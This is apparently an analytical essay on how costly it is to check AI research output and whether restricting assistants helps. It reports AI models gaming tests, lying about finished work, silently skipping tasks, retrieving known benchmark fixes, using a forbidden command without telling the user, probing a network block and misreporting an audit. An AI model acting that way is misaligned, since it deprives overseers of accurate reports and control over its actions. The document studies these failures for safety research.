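Research has no equivalent of a release count, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on expert judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data that no longer resemble what it is meant to handle. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't have looked up the answers because the originals were not yet public.

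The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The original authors scored the manuscripts 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data and wrote up the failures as negative findings. One grader objected that the agent had concluded that no usable signal existed after trying only a few. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways.

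Very little of the agent's work that week was usable, despite the number of experiments it ran and pages it wrote, although the graders found a few minor results of interest. Kirgis and colleagues explain that they could study only two papers because grading each one took days of work from experts on the exact question. If an expert spends several days reviewing six days of an agent's work and then rejects it, the net value of the project could easily be negative.

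The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. The design may also have made the agents look worse than they would in practice, because they had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing, and no researcher guided them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. With a cap on task length, a person would have reviewed the results at about that point, while there was still time to try something else, but it is unknown whether that would have rescued either project.

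OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, when it used agents for its own work, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed human intervention. A count of successful tasks therefore includes some work by people. The figure doesn't show how many hours people spent, because an intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, describe how OpenAI released a long AI-generated manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were still working through it a month later, when the company released more than 700 further manuscripts. These had reached different stages of verification, and some revisions and withdrawals followed. The episode is evidence of a backlog, but it doesn't measure the gap until somebody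 establishes how many of the results hold up and get used.

Journals also have a backlog, though it didn't begin with AI. Achim cites an estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce between 24% and 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and circumstances. But the share of review invitations accepted had already fallen from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, according to industry data.

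### What this implies for restricted assistants

These studies give good reason to subtract the effort of checking from raw output. But none of them compares a restricted assistant with an unrestricted one, so they don't establish that doing this favours restricted assistants.

The closest comparison is between generations of coding tools. Autocomplete can't run commands or carry out a task by itself, so a developer who has only autocomplete is using something like an action-restricted assistant. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised commits by about 40% and releases by about 10%, compared with 180% and 30% for all three generations together. Based on these figures, giving a developer only autocomplete instead of all three would cut output by half if measured in commits, but by about 15% if measured in releases.

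So the gap narrows, as the weaker form of the claim holds, but it doesn't close. Even the support for that weaker form is uncertain, because the models improved between one generation of tools and the next, so the figures mix the effect of restriction with the effect of a less capable model. The figures also don't show that autocompleted code was easier to check. About a quarter of autocomplete's percentage gain in commits carried through to releases, compared with a sixth for the full set of tools. Easier checking could produce that difference, but so could a fixed amount of human effort at the later stages, which would let the first increase in code through more easily than the next.

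A laboratory that gave up agents would also lose a lot in several of these settings. Developers with the full set of tools released 30% more software. At the company that set the target, output per developer was still about 50% higher on the main estimate, and the share of work that people had to undo did not rise. Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, but the company evidently thought the gain was worth the money. Kirgis and colleagues also point to several evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, including one from alignment research in which weaker models supervise the training of stronger ones. A program does most of the checking in such tasks, so a restricted assistant would save reviewers little time to make up for its lower output.

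Kirgis and colleagues could not try Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Someone with access to the model both with and without that limit should be able to run a direct test. They could give both versions the same unpublished question, have the original authors grade the results without knowing which version produced which, and record how long the grading took.

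## What makes research output cheap or expensive to check

The checking time κ and the detection rate η each cover several jobs, and a restriction may make some easier without affecting the others. Suppose an assistant reports that it has trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) and that the probe can detect when the model is lying. A reviewer has to decide whether the laboratory should build on this result.

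### The work of checking one result

The reviewer first works out what the claim is. For example, a write-up about a model lying may use "lying" both for stating something false and for stating something the model internally represents as false. If the assistant cites an earlier paper as having validated the data set, the reviewer then has to read that paper to see whether it did. Rerunning the code shows whether the reported accuracy can be reproduced, and reading the code may reveal that some test examples were also in the training data.

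The reviewer then has to test the inference. If the lies in the data set are longer than the true statements, the probe may only have learned to measure length. Even if the inference holds, the reviewer still has to decide what the result shows. A probe that detects lies when researchers instruct a model to lie may miss lies the model tells without such instructions.

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, a May 2026 position paper, Jiaqi Ma argues that much of the effort of checking research goes into judging validity, meaning whether the evidence, methods and assumptions support the claim. Reviewers can often form a first opinion about novelty and importance from an abstract, a figure and their knowledge of the field, but judging validity takes far longer because they have to follow the whole chain of reasoning.

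Ma blames prose for much of the work of checking research. A researcher has something like a graph in mind, with evidence and assumptions connected to the claims they support. Writing a paper flattens this graph into linear text. The author leaves out assumptions that would be tedious to list, and concedes a limitation in one paragraph without connecting it to the claims it weakens. Every reviewer then has to rebuild the graph before testing it. If an AI wrote the paper, there may never have been a graph, and a reviewer could spend an hour looking for a connection that doesn't exist.

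To address this, Ma proposes a "blueprint", a file that lists claims, evidence and assumptions separately and records which support which. Reviewers could then check one part of the argument at a time. Ma says nobody has fully tested whether this saves time, and the account of where the time goes is also based on argument rather than a timing study. Ma also accepts that empirical results need reproducing, and a clearer write-up doesn't make an experiment run faster.

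### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much a reviewer can verify depends heavily on the task. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use a scale from Leike that runs from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks have neither. The table lists five alignment tasks from crispest to fuzziest.

| Task | What a reviewer can check it against | What still takes judgement |
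|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Tests and a specification | Whether the specification is right |
| Raising a model's score on an alignment metric | The score | Whether alignment improved or only the score did |
| Red teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | Transcripts of misbehaviour | Which behaviours to look for, and how to read unclear transcripts |
| Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies for a stronger one | Some further experiments | Whether the two models are alike in the ways that matter |
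| Estimating the probability that a new model is not scheming | No direct test before deployment | How much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and how far the pieces overlap |

Bowkis and colleagues give experiment code as an example of a crisp task, and they treat the overall estimate about scheming as depending on some of the hardest judgements in the field. They don't rank the tasks in between, so the order of those tasks is debatable.

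A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the criteria are hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Giving reviewers more time may not help much when their judgement is flawed in this way, since κ rises while η stays low.

Alignment research has more fuzzy tasks than research on making models more capable. A capabilities researcher can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. An alignment researcher most wants to know whether a deployed model will do serious harm when it has the chance, and nobody can safely test that directly. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as honesty on a set of test questions, and must judge how relevant those are.

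Tasks that look crisp also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent doing red teaming chooses what to test, how to build the test environment and which results to present. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The code would still run, and a reviewer who reran it would get the same misleading result.

### What experiments can settle

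Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) draws a related distinction between empirical and conceptual research. Empirical alignment research is much like ordinary science. One of his examples is the finding that language models fine-tuned on insecure code become misaligned more broadly. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, change the training data and test each explanation's predictions.

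Reviewers of conceptual research can't rely on experiments or formal methods and mostly have to think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include early work on the risk that a trained model might itself become an optimizer with its own objective, and attempts to define agency. He classifies research as conceptual by how people can evaluate it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A topic can also change category. Deceptive alignment was largely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to run experiments on it.

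Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating empirical science and a much weaker one in philosophy and in predicting the future, where disagreements persist. He expects empirical alignment research to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics. It has an advantage over those fields because researchers can rerun a model whenever they like and look inside it. He is more worried about conceptual work. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the conclusions, but he considers even that level of agreement worryingly low.

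Easier checking is a more plausible benefit for empirical work than for conceptual arguments, because two reviewers who spend an extra day on a conceptual argument may still disagree as much as before.

### How restrictions could make checking easier

Restricting an assistant's subject makes its output more uniform. If a narrow model only writes critiques of summaries, reviewers can learn its common errors and use the same checklist every time. This should lower κ and, with practice, raise η. Reviewers of a general agent that writes both code and literature reviews would need a different checklist for each.

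Restricting an assistant to producing text removes the work of auditing its actions. An agent with tools produces a record of what it did as well as a result. A reviewer who looks only at the result may not learn that the agent edited a test until it passed, or ran an experiment twenty times and reported the best run. In the small trial by Queen and colleagues, reviewers who could search an agent's research records found far more planted errors than those who had only the paper and code. But a long record takes time to search. A non-agentic model has no such record, but somebody else has to run the experiment, and a fair comparison would include those hours even if nobody logs them as checking.

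A cap on task length lets a person see each step before the next one builds on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has ten steps, that the assistant has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, and that one wrong step ruins the result. The finished project is then right about 60% of the time. If a reviewer spends four hours on each finished project and catches 80% of the bad ones, about a third of all projects have to start again. Each accepted project then takes about 5.9 hours of checking, including time spent on rejected attempts.

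If the assistant stops after every step and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong steps, only about one step in 25 has to be redone. An accepted project takes between ten and eleven short checks, and the reviewer saves time if each check takes less than about 34 minutes. Accepted projects are right about equally often, 90% of the time with step-by-step checks and 88% with a single check at the end, so most of the benefit comes from wasting less work.

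However, some errors appear only when the steps are combined. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if every piece of evidence is sound, combining the pieces into a safety judgement is itself a hard and fuzzy task. A person who collects short answers from a restricted assistant has to combine them, and somebody has to check that work.

Restricting a model's knowledge probably does little for either κ or η. For example, filtering out every document about pathogens won't make a report on lie-detecting probes shorter or easier to follow. Carlsmith does suggest that developers could test methods of checking by keeping a recent result out of a model's training data. They could then see whether a given method helps people who don't know the field use the model to reach the right answer.

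### Citations and stated confidence

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how the format of an answer affects the share of output that people have to review. It tested models from four families on six kinds of financial-services document tasks, such as extracting set fields from a fund's terms and reconciling a balance with a transaction log. The models did each task with a plain prompt, and again with instructions to cite the source passage for each item, state their confidence and decline if the document didn't support an answer. In a further version, they also reread and corrected their own output.

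Ahuja then calculated what share of items a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with the least confident, to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. To avoid hindsight, Ahuja set the confidence cutoff on half the cases and applied it to the other half. A reviewer would have to inspect all of the plain output, but only 49% of the output with citations and stated confidence, which stayed within the error limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The self-checking version reduced the share to 44%, but it took more than twice as long to run as the plain version and stayed within the limit in 16 of 20.

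The models were no more accurate when they cited sources and stated their confidence, averaging 94.8% compared with 96.2% for plain output. The reduction in review therefore came from reviewers knowing where to look, which supports the idea that κ can fall while ρ stays about the same.

The 100% figure follows partly from Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer without stated confidence scores has no way to decide what to skip. But every model extracted the set fields perfectly in every version, so a firm that had learned this from a pilot could have skipped those items without confidence scores. The 49% figure is a share of items, not hours. Citations might make each remaining check faster, but the items with the lowest confidence might also be the slowest to resolve.

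Models' stated confidence was least useful on fuzzier tasks. When models summarized real financial filings, their confidence separated right claims from wrong ones barely better than chance, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a new model is scheming is also a fuzzy task, so a laboratory probably can't rely much on an assistant's stated confidence about it.

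One mistake in the study was in the answer key, which listed the wrong category for one client, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake. Ahuja's automated checks all passed, and the error was noticed only because a result looked implausible.

### Formal proof

Mathematics offers the easiest and most reliable checks. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from its definitions and axioms. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read the proof, even if it is a thousand pages long.

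On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, adding to mathematicians' backlog. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and that most results took around three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Mathematicians had to check the others by reading them.

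Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Lean catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about results without Lean proofs.

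Readers also had to work out which manuscripts deserved attention. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his own area and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. A laboratory could apply the same rule to any assistant, restricted or not, by holding back any output that had not passed a formal check.

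Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the formal theorem states the intended claim. A theorem about every AI system that meets some definition of "safe" is trivially true if no system meets the definition, and Lean will accept the proof. The model that finds an argument may also write the Lean version, as happened with an earlier set of results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A misreading of the problem could then carry over from the argument into the formal statement. To catch it, a reviewer has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which is much faster than reading the proof but still requires an expert.

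The written argument may also differ from the one that Lean checked. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came with a Lean version, but a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but Lean hasn't verified the paper's explanation of why.

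Little alignment research can take this form. Carlsmith lists some that might, including attempts to formalize agency and to state precisely when a developer can defend a model against backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). But for much of this work, the hard question is whether the formal definition captures what people are worried about, which Lean can't check.

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

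Leike's 2022 plan for automating alignment research relied on evaluation being substantially easier than production. Formal proof is a good example. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 to formalize and verify the solution. The final check in Lean takes hardly any of a reviewer's time. The gap between evaluation and production is smaller when a proof isn't formalized. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of another set of research-level proofs was hard to establish without expert review.

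Carlsmith considers a more general argument for Leike's position. If human researchers could eventually solve alignment on their own, they must be able to recognize good alignment research, or they would never know they had succeeded. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that they can recognize good research by other people. Reviewers usually have reason to believe a colleague was trying to get the right answer. A code review that catches honest mistakes may miss a deliberately hidden bug, and the errors of an assistant that has learned to please its reviewers could fall somewhere between honest mistakes and deliberate concealment. Researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so their judgement may not be very reliable even for human work.

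The critics mainly argue that training on human approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that approval is not good evidence of correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise. They add that whole fields have misjudged ideas for long periods without any AI involved. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed their minds.

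The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. "Easier" suggests a comparison between κ and the time a person would need to produce the same work, while the critics are mostly questioning η. Both sides could be right, since a reviewer can reach a verdict in a tenth of the time it took to do the work and still be wrong. The comparison with human effort is also less reassuring now that agents can produce work faster than reviewers can check it.

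There may not be much disagreement about crisp tasks. Bowkis and colleagues credit Leike with the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, and they cite a later piece of his for their claim that there has been minimal progress on training agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. People mainly disagree about how much of alignment research is hard to supervise, and restricting the assistant doesn't change that.

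### Whether the saving comes from the restriction

Much of what makes output easy to check comes from the task or the format, and a laboratory doesn't need a restricted assistant to get either. In Ahuja's study, the same models produced answers with and without citations, and the extra instructions added only about two seconds to the running time. OpenAI's Lean proofs came from a general model. Ma built the blueprint prototype so that AI agents could edit the files directly, and tested it mainly with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A laboratory could tell its unrestricted agent to report results in whichever format reviewers find easiest.

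In the worked example, a better format would reverse the result if it gave the unrestricted assistant the restricted one's checking time of 2 hours and detection rate of 0.95. Reviewers would then check 20 of its outputs a week, and its net research value would be 12.5, compared with 9.4 for the restricted assistant. At that detection rate, its value would still be higher as long as each check took less than about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If detection stayed at 0.8, each check would have to take less than about 1 hour and 40 minutes.

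The way a laboratory assigns work can also make a restricted assistant look better than it is. If the assistant gets the coding tasks and the agent gets the open questions, reviewers will spend less time checking the assistant's output. If the two swapped tasks, reviewers would probably find the agent's output just as quick to check.

But a format still contains only the agent's own description of its work. Ma accepts that people can fabricate a plausible blueprint as well as plausible prose, and that an author can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large entry. A careful reviewer therefore has to compare the agent's description with the record of what it did, which may be long. An assistant without tools leaves no such record.

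The objection doesn't apply to step-by-step checking either. An agent that has to stop for approval after every step is a restricted assistant, so any reviewer time the stops save comes from a restriction. An agent could instead record its intermediate results for later review without stopping, but by then it would already have built on any early mistake.

A strict format can also limit what an agent can do. A laboratory that accepts only results with Lean proofs, or only projects that divide into short checkable pieces, gives up most exploratory work, which is much of what it would have lost by restricting the agent directly.

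Restricting an assistant probably saves the most checking on long empirical projects, where the agent makes many choices that don't appear in the write-up. It likely saves little on short coding tasks, since the same tests work on anyone's code. Conceptual arguments usually have no experiments to audit, and the whole argument is on the page, so restricting the assistant that wrote it doesn't make it easier to judge.

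## Whether restricted assistants make fewer low-quality errors

In the worked example, both assistants were right 70% of the time. If the unrestricted assistant were right 60% of the time, its net research value would fall from 4.0 to 2.0 a week. The same drop in accuracy would lower the restricted assistant's value from 9.4 to 7.5. Restriction could plausibly raise or lower reliability, because it prevents some errors and causes others.

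Suppose again that an assistant reports a probe for detecting when a language model is lying. The assistant may have made an error of ignorance, such as relying on a data set without knowing that later work had discredited it. It may have presented careless work as finished, for example by skipping the control for sentence length, which is tedious to build. Or it may have gamed the test, which researchers often call reward hacking, by finding the correct labels in the names of the test files and using them to get a high score. An intention to sabotage the research would be a separate reason for distrust, and none of these errors requires one.

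Some errors are much easier to catch than others, so an assistant that makes more errors can still be the better one if its errors are easy to see. In the worked example's terms, a checked output is worth 0.5 if the assistant is right 60% of the time and reviewers catch 95% of its errors. It is worth slightly less than zero if the assistant is right 70% of the time but reviewers catch only half its errors.

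### Unfinished work presented as finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that agents oversold their results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large projects that ran unattended for a long time. The problems were worst on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check.

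When asked to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer that B is A) and run further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning it. Agents were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially where a reader wouldn't immediately notice the omission.

In another project, agents wrote a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions in the first version gave the answer to an intermediate step. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, but it pointed the flaw out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. Agents that had left work undone also typically admitted it as soon as he asked whether they had followed all the instructions.

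A reviewer can catch many of these errors with one blunt question, which takes almost no effort. Getting the work finished is harder. One agent was supposed to convert some code to a new design but mostly added new functions that nothing used. When Greenblatt explicitly told it to remove the old versions, it removed only some of them and again didn't mention the rest.

Greenblatt suspects that, during training, developers have rewarded models for work that looked successful on tasks that are hard to check, so skipping a difficult part could earn more reward than trying it and visibly failing. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes from various learned habits more than from a deliberate plan. If he is right, restricting an assistant after training leaves the tendency in place and only changes how often it can appear.

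This is one experienced user's account, without counts, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. He says that his use is unusual and that people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming should see far fewer of these problems. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than doing the work, and alignment research has many such tasks.

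### How often models cheat or falsely claim success

Testers can measure this tendency by giving a model a programming task that has no honest solution. The evaluation company Apollo Research ran a test of this kind on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published the results in the model's system card. GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions on Apollo's other tests of whether a model conceals important information.

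Anthropic measures how often a model tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks. The rates below come from its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as reported in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 45% | 45% | 40% | 37.5% | 45% |
| With an instruction not to cheat | 25% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 12.5% |

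All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts for each. If so, the 95% confidence interval around 45% runs from roughly 30% to 60%, and most of the differences in the first row could be due to chance, but the effect of the instruction on Opus 4.7 is probably real. A sentence in the prompt may therefore prevent more cheating than some restrictions would, without reducing output. Instructions don't always help, though. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface, *Reward Hacking* reports that Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time with a neutral prompt and 31.6% with an instruction not to cheat.

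Attempting to cheat a test and lying about having finished are different behaviours, so the 45% and the 29% don't show which company's models are more honest. Both figures also come from conditions that made the misbehaviour unusually tempting. Most programming tasks have a solution, but research is less favourable because an agent asked to find a working lie detector may be looking for something that doesn't exist, and nobody can tell it so in advance.

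Rates in everyday use are much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports on a test that used real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results. OpenAI also says in its system card that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The one-in-400 figure probably leaves out much of what Greenblatt describes, because a user might not strongly object to a missing control, or even notice it.

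Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how far test results and everyday experience can differ. When Anthropic planted flaws in data sets or in the code for analysing them, the model identified the problem every time. Yet people who tried it before release, inside and outside the company, complained of overconfident claims, some based on data the model had made up. Outside users also said it sometimes did less than they asked. Greenblatt noticed a similar gap with earlier models, whose system cards had led him to expect much better behaviour than he saw.

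Gaming can also inflate unrestricted models' raw scores and so exaggerate how much capability restriction removes. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, expressed in hours of skilled human work. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If a restricted assistant had a time horizon of four hours and no opportunity to cheat, the unrestricted model's horizon would be about three times as long under the first scoring rule and nearly seventy times as long under the second.

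### Why reviewers may miss these errors

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. They give five reasons, and restriction helps with only some of them.

Restricting an assistant helps most by reducing the amount of research it produces. A large body of research makes reviewers hurry and creates more hidden overlaps between the pieces of evidence in a safety assessment. A laboratory could also get this benefit by requesting less work from an unrestricted assistant.

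A solution to alignment might also rest on arguments that people can't follow, for instance arguments that use concepts unlike any humans have. A laboratory that uses only short answers on narrow topics from its AI assistants is less likely to come across such an argument and have to check it. But if the argument is correct, the laboratory also misses the solution.

Training on human approval leaves errors that are just as hard to notice whether or not the assistant has tools. Errors are easier to find in a narrow model trained to predict experimental results, because its training compares its predictions with what happened. However, this training method may be practical only for narrow tasks.

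Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make different mistakes from humans. Language models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who or what wrote a text. If an assistant writes the test scenarios, the model under test might recognize them as artificial from features that no human reviewer would think to check. An assistant that only produces text would leave the same clues.

Finally, errors may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers share biases, just as copies of a model do, and that comparing papers two at a time may miss the correlation, since a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. Restriction could make this worse if a laboratory filters the same material out of every assistant, because they would all have the same gap in their knowledge. Several narrow models trained on different data might make more varied mistakes, but the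 laboratory would have to choose them for that purpose.

### Shorter tasks

Limiting the length of tasks is probably the most promising way to reduce careless work. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it approached the end of its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at roughly 500,000 to 700,000. Ending each session well before that point would avoid many of these early stops. It also helped to have another agent divide the project into smaller tasks, review each worker's output and assign whatever was missing.

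But an agent told about a limit can use it as an excuse to stop early, as agents did when Greenblatt gave them a budget. Some of those agents also cited time constraints that didn't exist. A laboratory would therefore do better to assign a small task than a large one with a deadline.

The GPT-5.5 system card has one of the few comparisons of how reliable models are on research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI tested models on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, and it was less reliable on the bugs that OpenAI thought had taken longer. On another 20 problems that had each taken a team more than a day, the best of the three models tested solved 5.8%.

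This is only moderate evidence for shorter tasks. The estimates of how long each bug had taken were very rough, and the slower bugs were presumably also harder. Stopping the assistant after an hour wouldn't make a two-day bug any easier. Somebody would have to break the problem into parts the assistant can handle, and for many bugs, finding those parts is most of the work. An assistant may also reach a wrong diagnosis despite working carefully, so the results don't show whether assistants are more careless on longer tasks.

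### Fewer tools

Removing tools takes away some ways of gaming a test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, tested the same models with and without restrictions. The models had to fix real bugs from public software projects on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In the standard setting, they could search the web and the project's history. In the strict setting, Jain removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages.

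On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting scored 87.1% in the standard setting and 73.0% in the strict one. An AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts in the standard setting and concluded that 63% of the successes had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

About 55 of the 87 percentage points that Opus 4.8 scored came from retrieved fixes, but the restriction lowered its score by only 14 points. If the restriction affected only those tasks, the model could solve about three quarters of them without looking up the answer, so the restriction reduced gaming much more than it reduced ability.

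It also raised the rate of wrong outputs from 12.9% to 27.0%. A programmer who only wanted a bug fixed would be happy with the copied fix, but an open research question has no fix to copy. The strict score is therefore probably a better guide to how an agent would perform on such questions, and the standard score exaggerates what a laboratory loses by restricting the agent.

More effort may also lead to more gaming. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap between the two settings for Opus 4.8 was 9.1 points at maximum effort and between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lowest effort levels. Jain adds that the model tried to cheat more often when prompted to work without stopping.

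Cursor's article is the closest available evidence to a controlled test of tool access, but it covers only software repair and counts passed tests, so it doesn't capture careless work that still passes. Cursor also has a commercial interest, because the article recommends private benchmarks such as its own CursorBench. However, Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, a result unfavorable to the company.

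Taking away more tools would cause a different problem, because an assistant that can't run code can't find out that its script crashes or reports an accuracy above 100%. Its work will contain more simple bugs, and somebody else will have to run the code to find them. These bugs take little time to detect, and in the worked example the restricted assistant's reviewers have ten spare hours a week to look for them. Bugs that let the code run and produce plausible results are more worrying, and an agent might find some of them by experimenting. But an agent with tools won't necessarily test its work properly. Greenblatt's agents tended to avoid testing a whole program and instead ran small tests that were likely to pass.

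When a limit exists only as an instruction, an assistant can make an additional error by breaking it. During internal use, a nearly final version of Opus 5 couldn't reach a web page with its approved tool, so it used a command that its instructions clearly ruled out. According to Anthropic, it didn't tell the user. An earlier version tried to get around a network block in a sealed environment, but the block worked. A reviewer can rely on a block like that without checking the record to see whether the agent obeyed it.

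### Missing knowledge and invented answers

Restricting an assistant's knowledge directly increases errors of ignorance. An assistant that has never read about honeypots might design one that any model would recognize as a test, and might miss the same weakness in somebody else's design, because the filter removed the knowledge needed to spot it.

Filtering can also weaken nearby skills, although the measured effects vary with the method. *Deep Ignorance* observed no loss of unrelated abilities after filtering out material on biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested the removal of medical knowledge and found that, for the same loss of medical ability, filtering whole documents weakened a model's harmless abilities more than filtering individual tokens did. The side effects therefore depend heavily on how precisely a developer can separate out the unwanted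 material. This would probably be difficult in alignment research, where papers on how models might deceive their evaluators often also explain how to evaluate them.

Gaps in an assistant's knowledge do less damage if it says when it doesn't know something. Anthropic tested this by having models answer factual questions without web search or other sources. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher, because it declined to answer less often. Anthropic also reviewed more than a million records from Opus 5's training and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. An assistant that does this would fill a gap left by filtering with something plausible, and it couldn't correct itself without a search tool.

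Models can also tell people what they want to hear without using any tools. When users pressed Opus 5 to accept claims it could recognize as false, it gave in more often than Claude Sonnet 5 or Mythos Preview did, though less often than Anthropic's other recent models. An early version also cut corners in a test that required it to audit expenses. It noticed that two rules covered the same receipt and wrote in its visible reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but its report counted the receipt twice without mentioning this. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced the phrase "the grader likely won’t care", although the task hadn't mentioned a grader. Such translations can be wrong, but the evidence of double counting comes from the report itself.

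Greenblatt found that models barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, and often seemed to be bluffing. The output of these tasks is almost entirely text, so taking away an assistant's tools is unlikely to improve it. Limiting its length may not help either, because a shorter essay can have just as little substance.

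## When output can be relied on without a full check

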